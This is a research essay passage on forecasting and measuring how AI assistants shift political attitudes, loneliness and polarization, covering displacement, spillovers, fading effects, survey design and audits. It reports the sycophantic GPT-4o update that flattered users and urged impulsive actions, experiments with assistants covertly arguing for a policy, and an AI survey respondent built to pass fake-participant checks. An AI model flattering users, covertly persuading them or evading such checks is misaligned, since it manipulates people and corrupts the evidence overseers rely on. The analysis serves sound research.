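The formula compares an assistant with nothing, but people who talk to an assistant would otherwise have been doing something else. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from American home computers to find out what. Households that adopt ChatGPT differ from those that don't, so the researchers predicted adoption from what each household browsed in 2021. Those that spent more time on sites a chatbot could replace were more likely to start using ChatGPT later.

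Between 2022 and 2024, adopting ChatGPT reduced the share of browsing time that households spent on search sites by about 18 percentage points and on news sites by about 4 points, and raised the share spent on games by about 10 points. The estimated effect on social media was a 1-point rise, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 8. The data also exclude phones, where people do much of their scrolling.

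In these households, the time people spent on ChatGPT came from search and news, which weakens the prediction that assistants will calm politics by drawing people away from social media. People who read less news may see fewer political arguments of any kind, and that could change their attitudes even if ChatGPT never mentions politics.

Displacement can also change the sign of an effect. Suppose a voter would have asked her uncle about a ballot measure, and he would have moved her 5 points towards yes. She asks an assistant instead, and it moves her 4 points towards yes. A survey experiment with a comparison group that chatted about autumn would report an effect of +4, but the assistant's effect on her vote, compared with asking her uncle, is −1. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) identifies a gap in the evidence here. Researchers need to know how often AI persuasion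 displaces other persuasion, and how often it displaces none, before they can estimate its net effect on society.

Contact with friends is the clearest case outside politics. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, 18.8% of written answers described seeking more contact with others, through longer conversations or reaching out more. A study of how well assistants answer practical questions would have missed the loss of contact that came with using AI.

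### People influence one another

Most experiments assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference", and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as clearly vulnerable in social settings.

In 2012 Robert Bond and colleagues reported an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, some of whom saw a message on the day of the 2010 congressional elections encouraging them to vote. They estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote and indirectly led another 280,000 to vote, through their friends. Multiplying the direct effect by the number of users would have missed most of these extra votes.

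An experiment can underestimate the effect of everyone having an assistant if the treated group influences the comparison group. In a hypothetical town, half the residents get a slanted assistant that moves their views by 1 point, and each of them passes on 0.3 points to a neighbour who doesn't have one. The measured difference between the groups would be 0.7 points. If everyone had the assistant, each person would move by 1 point directly and 0.3 through a neighbour, or 1.3 in total. In the basic income experiment, the participants were scattered among millions of voters and probably seldom met. This limited the treated group's influence on the comparison group, but it also meant that hardly anyone in the study could be influenced by a neighbour with the same assistant.

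*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok had a positive value to individual users but a negative value to them as a group. The study asked more than 1,000 American college students what four weeks of TikTok were worth to them. On average, users would pay $55 to keep their own access while everyone else kept theirs, but they would also pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for themselves and every other user on campus. The most common reason students gave for using a product they wished nobody had was fear of missing out. An economist who offered TikTok to one student at a time would conclude that it made students better off.

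Assistants could work in a similar way. The people who gave up AI for two weeks still had friends who used it, and those friends presumably kept asking an assistant for recipes instead of phoning them. If a whole circle of friends had quit, each might have received more calls, and loneliness might have fallen by more than 0.10 SD.

Zhao and colleagues add that, as the number of non-users shrinks, it becomes harder to learn anything by giving people an assistant for the first time. The remaining non-users will also be increasingly unusual, and even they will hear what assistants told their friends.

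### Effects that build up

Small effects could accumulate over years, which is the best argument against forecasts of small change. How much they accumulate depends almost entirely on whether each one fades completely.

In the social media pilot, the effect shrank from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks, which means that roughly 84% of it survived each week. If an assistant adds the same small effect every week, and each week's contribution fades at that rate, the total levels off:

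long-run effect = weekly effect ÷ (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6 × weekly effect

A weekly effect of 0.01 SD would therefore never add up to much more than 0.06 SD. But if a tenth of each week's effect were permanent, that part would add 0.001 SD a week, or about 0.05 SD after a year and 0.5 SD after ten years.

No existing experiment can distinguish these two cases. Velez and colleagues found no sign of build-up in seven weekly surveys, with estimates ranging from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, but those estimates were far too imprecise to detect a rise of 0.001 SD a week.

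In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly whether the effects of successive articles add up. They had 7,393 Americans read a short article, either about legalising marijuana in the style of MSNBC or Fox News, or about grocery shopping. Some read a second article a week later. The effect of a single article could last for a week or more, but they concluded that testing whether a second article adds to the first would take an unrealistic number of participants. A rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Detecting an extra effect of 0.03 standard deviations would therefore take about 18,000 people in each group, and at least as many again for each subgroup of interest.

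*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats shifted people's moral judgements for at least 14 days, whereas the effects of social conformity usually disappear within about three days. The researchers argue that even subtle effects could add up to large changes when billions of people rely on chatbots. That is possible, but two weeks is too short to show whether any of the shift was permanent.

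Public attitudes also change as younger people replace older ones who grew up with different views, which is partly why approval of marriage between Black and white Americans grew. If assistants influence children's ideas about politics or right and wrong, experiments on adults whose views are already formed will miss it. The effect would appear in national surveys only as those children grew up.

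### Shocks and changing products

Some events change how many people use assistants and which ones they use. According to BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT*, uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by more than 295% in March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had turned down. Some of those users moved to Claude. The share of Americans who use an assistant may hardly have changed, but anyone forecasting ChatGPT's influence would have needed to anticipate the Pentagon deal.

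Other shocks, like the sudden fall in Australian loneliness, change the outcome itself and can easily be much larger than the assistants' effect in a forecast of the national level.

Companies also change the product while researchers are studying it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, so an experiment that began on 25 April would have measured a version that was gone by the end of the month.

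OpenAI failed to forecast even the update's behaviour, though it had the model, the training data and a trial on real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. It was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year.

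Models' measured political behaviour also varies between releases. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models treat matched requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%, so a forecaster who extended the trend from the first two would have wrongly predicted a further fall. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 had stopped adapting its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. Researchers can no longer query the older release, Grok 3, to study it further.

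A model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a team that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's developer interface. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concludes that an audit result can become outdated when a company changes its model, and that nothing in the result shows this has happened.

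### Forecasts that undo themselves

A widely publicised forecast that assistants will manipulate voters may change the outcome by putting voters on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested roughly this with 3,208 Americans who talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that people can instruct such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in beliefs by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%) and did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

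If a famous forecast had the same effect as this warning, it would halve the third term of the formula, and the forecast would look exaggerated. The reduction might be smaller in practice, because people read the warning just before the conversation, whereas they may have read a news story about AI persuasion weeks earlier. Warnings also did not reduce the influence of biased writing suggestions in experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

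Companies can react as well. After withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. A forecast of growing harm from flattery, based on the April model, would have missed the company's effort to fix the problem. Some warnings about AI in the 2024 elections may have failed to come true because they led platforms and election officials to prepare. But the difficulty of persuading voters by any means explains the same outcome even without those preparations.

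### Which way the omissions push

Of the factors left out, build-up over time and influence between people are the most likely to make the true effects larger. They would have to multiply the national shift of 0.009 SD about elevenfold to reach 0.1 SD. That is conceivable, since friends multiplied the direct effect by nearly six in the Facebook voting experiment. But turnout is easier to pass on than an opinion about basic income, because hearing that a friend has voted gives people a reason to vote too, while people who hear a friend's argument often disagree with it.

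Warnings, opponents' replies and competition from other news would mostly make effects smaller. Displacement and changes to the product could make them larger or smaller. A company could train its assistant to persuade much harder than Velez and colleagues did. But when they generated openly persuasive replies to real users' messages, software that predicts users' preferences scored those replies 0.41 SD lower than the discreet ones. Users also tend to like flattery, as OpenAI's trial showed. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to make assistants agreeable than to make them argue.

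### What a forecaster can still predict

GPT-4's forecasts showed that the sign of an effect is easier to predict than its size in survey experiments, but for national attitudes the size is often easier to predict. A forecaster can reasonably predict that assistants will move opinion on a well-known political issue by less than 0.1 SD over the next year or two, because few conversations concern any one issue and the effects fade. Whether that shift will increase or reduce polarization depends on what assistants replace and how companies tune them, and both are much harder to predict.

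The near future is easier to forecast than the distant one, because surveys and usage records can supply the first two terms of the formula. But very short studies can mislead. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which follows 45,386 households, finds that people use conventional search engines more in the first weeks after adopting ChatGPT and less later on. A one-month experiment would have suggested that ChatGPT was good for Google Search. A forecast over decades depends mainly on whether some part of each small effect is permanent, which nobody has measured.

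Average effects are easier to forecast than differences between groups. In the basic income experiment, people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and those who hadn't moved by 0.021 SD. Even with 2,566 people, this threefold difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). Group differences are easier to forecast when the groups differ in exposure. Older Americans use ChatGPT much less than younger ones, so a forecaster can fairly safely predict smaller direct effects on them over the next few years. Forecasters have no comparable basis for predicting whether the effects will be larger for conservatives or for liberals.

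## What would have to be measured to check a forecast?

Checking a forecast about AI assistants requires surveys that track the outcome, records of how people use assistants, regular tests of what assistants write, long randomized experiments, and a public list of forecasts with rules for scoring them. Some version of each existed by the end of 2026, but different organisations run them for different purposes, and few of them follow the same people.

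### Surveys of the outcomes

Four long-running series cover polarization, prejudice and life satisfaction.

| Series | Who runs it | What it measures | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies | University of Michigan and Stanford University | Feelings about the parties, positions on issues | Presidential election years |
| General Social Survey | NORC at the University of Chicago | Happiness, attitudes to race and gender | Usually every two years |
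| Gallup World Poll | Gallup | Life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 ladder, in more than 140 countries | Most years |
| Project Implicit | A nonprofit that psychologists founded | Implicit and explicit bias | Continuously |

The election study has run only one full survey since ChatGPT appeared. That was in autumn 2024, and the next is due in 2028. Gallup sells access to the individual answers behind its World Poll, so outsiders can't easily check how the average was calculated. Project Implicit has data for every month, but its participants are volunteers. Its average could change without anyone becoming more or less prejudiced, for example if professors stopped assigning its tests to their students.

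A change in survey method can also look like a change in people. The election study used to interview people mostly face to face but now surveys them mostly online. Matthew Tyler and Shanto Iyengar found that this switch exaggerated the rise in measured hostility between the parties, although much of the long-term rise was real. The General Social Survey moved mostly online in 2021, and the share of Americans who called themselves very happy fell from about 30% in 2018 to about 20% in 2021. The pandemic probably caused some of that fall, but some may have come from people admitting unhappiness more readily online than to an interviewer.

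Two of the measures from the 2020 forecasting tournaments would now be hard to continue. The tournaments measured polarization using Gallup's approval ratings of individual politicians, which Gallup announced in early 2026 it would stop publishing. The Forecasting Collaborative reported life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, but the scores were software estimates based on Twitter posts, and in 2023 Twitter ended the free access to its data that many researchers relied on.

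Survey answers may also now come from language models instead of people. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks that online surveys use to catch careless or fake participants. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that replacing human answers with AI-generated ones could cut opinion research off from the people it is supposed to describe.

AI answers would distort some measures more than others. Among real people with similar incomes, Powdthavee found that life satisfaction answers had a typical spread of 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 for the answers GPT-5.6 Luna predicted for the same people. Suppose that one in ten answers in a survey came from such a model and that the model got the average right:

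√(0.9 × 2.17² + 0.1 × 0.86²) ≈ 2.08

The average would be correct, but the spread would shrink by 4%, as if people's lives had become more alike. The same could happen to a measure of ideological polarization, and a forecast that assistants would bring people together would seem to be right.

The best protection is to choose people at random from a list of addresses, as the election study and the General Social Survey do. A bot can't volunteer for a survey open only to selected households. A person who is invited can still ask an assistant what to answer, though, and these surveys cost far more than online panels.

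Even a perfect survey has sampling error. In a random sample of 2,000 people, the average has an error of:

1 ÷ √2,000 ≈ 0.022 SD

The rough estimate of how much a slanted assistant could shift national attitudes was 0.009 SD. To detect a change of even 0.01 SD between two surveys with 80% power, each would need about 157,000 people. National surveys can therefore test predictions of large effects, such as 0.1 SD or more, but they can't distinguish a tiny effect from none.

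### Who uses assistants, and for what

Surveys of use are the easiest exposure data to get, but their results differ. Besides the British figures of 92.7% and 58%, Enock and Margetts cite a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which 40% of the public had used a chatbot. Some of the difference is real growth in use, and some comes from how each survey recruited participants.

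The questions are also too broad to show who encounters political content. Enock and Margetts asked how often people have deep conversations with chatbots, giving religion, morality, politics and music as examples. People who talk about jazz every night would give the same answer as people who argue about immigration that often. The answers ranged from "never" to "very often", so they don't give a forecaster a number to use in a formula. The researchers have published the questionnaire and anonymised data, so others could repeat the survey with a question about politics alone.

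People also misjudge how much they use AI. In the follow-up to the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had quit for longer reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the comparison group, but the difference was only 0.11 SD in the ChatGPT records that people shared. Some may have cut down on other assistants, which the records don't cover, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

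Companies have the most accurate records. Zhao and colleagues cite research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and Anthropic published its own count of political conversations before the 2026 midterms. But the companies decide what to count, when to publish and which categories to use, and outsiders can't check the figures. The reports also contain no information about users' attitudes, so they could show that political conversations doubled in October but not whether the people having them became more hostile.

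Researchers can compare each person's donated chat records with their survey answers over time. Users of the main assistants can download their own conversations, and in the European Union they have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. So far, researchers have mostly done this in single studies that ended after a few weeks or months. A standing panel would have to collect records and surveys for years, and include people who don't use assistants.

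Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The research must concern risks within the EU, which include harm to elections, public debate and mental wellbeing. The law would therefore help measure most of the outcomes that forecasters care about, but only among Europeans.

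The law doesn't mention assistants, and how far it covers one depends on whether it is built into another service or offered as a separate app. It covers AI features inside a service that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as the AI summaries in Google Search. The Commission applied the law to Grok on this basis in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into how X had built the chatbot into its platform. A separate app is harder to classify. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. Designating it as a search engine wouldn't necessarily give researchers access to conversations in which people discuss their marriage or their politics without using search.

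Access required by law can also be slow or incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Dated records of what assistants write

If hostility between the parties rises one year and falls the next, a forecaster needs to know whether the AI assistants changed in between. Newspapers, universities and AI companies have tested models for political slant and flattery, but mostly in one-off tests with their own questions and scoring. Nobody publishes results from asking the same products the same questions over a long period.

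The closest thing is a shared set of tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform that scores assistants on helpful and harmful behaviour, using criteria that experts helped to develop. Simulated users with the personalities of teenagers or adults have six-turn conversations with each model. Because the platform is open, anyone could rerun the tests on every new release. Despite its name, the benchmark measures how models behave, not how they affect real people, and six turns is short compared with months of using an assistant that remembers the user.

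Such tests need to be frequent to catch short-lived changes. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o about four days after releasing it, so a weekly test would have had about a 57% chance of falling within that period, and a monthly test about 13%.

Testers also need to ask enough questions to detect a change. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's answers to political questions are one-sided and that testers ask 500 such questions each week. The standard error will be 1.3 percentage points for the share they measure each week and 1.9 points for the difference between two weeks. They could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 15%, but not a rise to 12%.

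Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could catch a company secretly persuading its users, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. That is true in principle, but an auditor would also need to know how often the assistant used to raise a subject, which is another reason to keep a dated series. In the Velez experiment, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who ran 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, since 0.966¹⁰⁰ is about 3%. But three or four mentions among 100 conversations about money, work and holidays wouldn't look suspicious without an earlier rate to compare them with.

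Counting how often an assistant mentions a policy isn't enough either. The assistant argued more readily for basic income than against it. Participants had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy when their assistant supported it, and 1.8 when it opposed it. The opposing arguments often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while the supporting ones usually left out its drawbacks. An audit that scored only the balance within each answer would judge the two versions very differently, although the researchers had given them mirror-image instructions. Velez and colleagues add that a company steering users broadly left or right would have to change answers on many topics, which would make it easier to catch than one pushing a single policy.

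To build a public series of answers, testers would put a fixed set of questions to the ordinary apps every day and save each answer with its date and the model's name. They would keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train for them, and use both new accounts and accounts with long histories. This would cost little compared with a national survey. The main things missing are an organisation to run it for many years and permission from the companies, whose terms often restrict automated use of their apps.

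### Longer and larger experiments

Most randomized studies of assistants have lasted from a few minutes to eight weeks. In *AI RCTs Are Booming*, Wani (2026) expects the number of randomized trials of AI to keep growing, but warns that they are hard to run on a technology that changes fast and that more and more people already use.

A study needs fewer people if their earlier answers predict their later ones well. If a woman's views on basic income in September are nearly the same as in July, researchers can subtract most of what makes her different from other participants and look for an effect in what remains. The rule of thumb for 80% power then becomes:

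people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − share of variation that earlier answers explain) ÷ d²

The effect of the hidden arguments about basic income was 0.034 SD.

| Share of variation that earlier answers explain | People needed per group to detect 0.034 SD |
|---|---|
| None | 13,600 |
| Half | 6,800 |
| 80% | 2,700 |

The last row is roughly what Velez and colleagues achieved. With 1,154 people in the slanted group and 1,412 in the others, comparing only the groups' final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.040 SD. Theirs was 0.018, which implies that earlier answers explained about 80% of the variation. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of the study would still have slightly less than an even chance of finding it with a two-sided test, and reaching 80% power would take more than twice as many people.

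Asking people the same question every week makes the estimates more precise, but it can also make their opinions less likely to change, as may have happened in the basic income experiment. A long study could ask half the participants often and the other half only at the start and the end, to see whether the repeated questions change the result.

A study of slow effects would also have to last longer. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the economic news and suggested topics they added to their app, it would have taken 11 more weeks for 60% of the slanted group to see a mention of basic income.

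Participants also drop out. About 19% of those in the basic income experiment didn't complete the final survey at eight weeks, and 29% of Zhao and colleagues' participants were missing two weeks after the experiment ended. If a panel kept losing 19% every eight weeks, only about a quarter would remain after a year, and researchers would have to recruit around 10,500 people per group to finish with 2,700. Losses usually slow after the first few weeks, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic. A bigger worry is that the people who leave may be the ones the assistant affected most.

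Researchers can randomize in three practical ways. They can pay people to give up assistants, as Zhao and colleagues did. They can give assistants to people who don't have them, though the number of such people in rich countries shrinks every year. Or a company can release a new feature to a random half of its users first.

Companies already release updates in stages and compare users who have them with users who don't, usually to measure whether people like the product and keep using it. If a company also let independent researchers survey both groups about loneliness or politics, an ordinary product launch would become a very large randomized experiment. The comparison ends when everyone gets the feature, so to study slow effects a company would have to withhold it from a small random group for a year or more.

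None of these designs captures how people influence one another. For that, researchers would have to randomize whole towns or campuses, which requires many more people because residents of one town resemble each other. Suppose that 2% of the variation in an attitude is between towns and that researchers survey 100 people in each. The required sample then rises by a factor of:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 3

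A study would need about 400 towns in each group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD if it didn't adjust for earlier answers. If it did, and those answers explained 80% of the variation, it would need about 80 towns in each group. It would need fewer if influence between neighbours made the effect larger.

### Forecasts and results on the public record

Social scientists already register experiments before running them. The AEA RCT Registry, run by the American Economic Association, listed 12,910 trials by the end of June 2026. An entry describes the planned treatment and outcomes, so researchers can't quietly switch to whichever outcome gave the best result.

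Registered plans can supply questions for forecasters. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* took questions about results from such plans, including 17 on a trial of whether personal conversations with AI reduce loneliness. The Social Science Prediction Platform, founded by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, collects people's predictions about studies before the results are known. Both concern experimental results, which are easier to forecast than national trends.

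Without a list of all forecasts about how language models will change public attitudes, people will remember the few that came true. For national and global trends, the closest thing to such a list is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, but its surveys have included few questions about prejudice or hostility between political parties. The panel also doesn't record forecasts made elsewhere, such as an essay predicting that chatbots will end polarization.

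A useful register would record each forecast with its date, its resolution criterion and the benchmark it has to beat. It would need a rule for cases where a survey changes its wording or closes, as Gallup's approval series did, and funding to score the forecasts years later, when the forecasters may have lost interest.

Someone also has to collect the evidence as it arrives. Ordinary research reviews go out of date quickly in this field. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 20 studies of cause and effect in its March edition and 52 in its November update. A living review avoids this problem by adding new studies at regular intervals.

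In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, which reviews randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues take from it, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. That is more than 13 times the effect of the hidden arguments, although those were about a policy rather than false beliefs.

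The Observatory doesn't cover polarization, loneliness, life satisfaction, or most forms of prejudice, and nobody has started a comparable review for them. A living review also has the limits of the studies it collects. If nearly all of them test paid ten-minute conversations, adding another hundred will give a very precise estimate of the effect of those conversations, but it won't measure the effects of longer or unpaid use.

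Faster methods could help reviewers keep up. The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) is working with other institutions on a tool that uses AI to combine studies faster without lowering quality (BITSS, *DEVIDENCE*, 2026).

### What a checkable forecast would look like

Here is an invented forecast about affective polarization that would need only methods that already exist.

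| Part | What the forecast specifies |
|---|---|
| Population | US adults who lean towards either main party and used an assistant less than once a week in January 2027, chosen at random from a list of addresses |
| Treatment | A year's free subscription to an assistant of their choice, starting on 1 February 2027 |
| Comparison group | A random half of the participants, who get the same subscription a year later |
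| Measure | Rating of their own party minus rating of the other party, on the election study's 0-to-100 thermometers, always asked online |
| Date | The last two weeks of January 2028 |
| Forecast | The average gap will be 1 point smaller in the group with the subscription than in the comparison group |
| Naive benchmark | No difference between the groups |
| Score | The size of the forecast's error, compared with the size of the benchmark's error |
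| Cancelled if | Fewer than 60% of either group answer the final survey |

If the researchers find that the gap is 0.8 points smaller in the group with the subscription, the forecaster's error is 0.2 and the benchmark's is 0.8, so the forecaster wins. If the gap is 0.3 points smaller, the errors are 0.7 and 0.3, and the forecaster loses despite being right about the direction.

The study would have to be big enough to tell the two apart. Assume that people's scores typically vary by 30 points, so that 1 point is about 0.033 SD. With 6,800 people finishing in each group, and earlier answers explaining half the variation, the sampling error of the measured difference is:

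30 × √(2 × 0.5 ÷ 6,800) ≈ 0.36 points

The forecaster beats the benchmark whenever the measured gap is more than half a point smaller. If the true effect is exactly 1 point, the forecaster will still lose about one time in 12 because of sampling error. With 500 people per group, that would happen more than one time in three. One result would therefore be weak evidence of someone's skill, and a register would need to collect dozens of forecasts like this from each person.

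A forecaster who also wants to predict the national level could register a separate forecast for the 2028 election study, with the 2024 figure as the benchmark. If the two forecasts are scored separately, a bitter campaign that shifts the national level won't affect the assessment of who best understood assistants' influence.

The invented forecast has limits that its author should state. It covers people who rarely used assistants before, and they may react differently from daily users. Some of the comparison group will start using assistants on their own, so the result measures the effect of being given a subscription, which is smaller than the effect of using an assistant. The participants will also still live among people who get their political views from other sources.

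### Privacy, cost and dependence on companies

Chat records contain details of illnesses, debts and arguments with relatives, some involving people who never agreed to take part. Linking them with survey answers about politics would produce a very sensitive dataset. Researchers can often manage with less data. In their follow-up survey, Zhao and colleagues let participants share only the times and numbers of their messages, and 326 of the 442 people who answered it did so. That is enough to measure how much someone uses an assistant but not whether they talk about politics. For that, a program on the participant's own computer could sort each conversation by subject and send the researchers only the totals. The program would make mistakes, and to find them researchers would need a smaller group of volunteers willing to share the text.

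The cost varies widely with the study's design. Velez and colleagues offered $4 for each active week, or at most about $100,000 for 3,160 people over eight weeks, not counting surveys or running the models. Subscriptions at $20 a month for both groups in the invented forecast would cost about $3.3 million, before recruitment and surveys. Paying 2,700 people Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week to give up AI for a year would cost about $5.6 million, and many people would refuse. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, so a government or a large foundation could afford even the most expensive of these studies. It is much harder to find a funder who will commit for the ten years that a study of slow effects may need.

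Researchers can do a lot without the companies. Zhao and colleagues used their own software to block more than 30 assistants, and Velez and colleagues built an assistant that people used for three months. But an assistant built for a study isn't the same as ChatGPT, and only a company can randomize a change to its product, tell researchers exactly when the product changed, or keep an old version available for comparison.

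The Meta studies of the 2020 election are a partial model for working with a company that makes AI assistants, since the academics controlled the analysis. But Meta's emergency changes to its feed may have affected the comparison group, so an agreement with an assistant company should require it to log every change that could affect participants and give the researchers the log when the study ends.

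Another weakness of voluntary agreements is that a company expecting bad results can refuse. The published studies would then come mostly from companies that expected good results, and forecasters would learn too little about the worst products. A legal duty to allow such research would reduce this problem, but the European rules give researchers access to data without obliging companies to run experiments.
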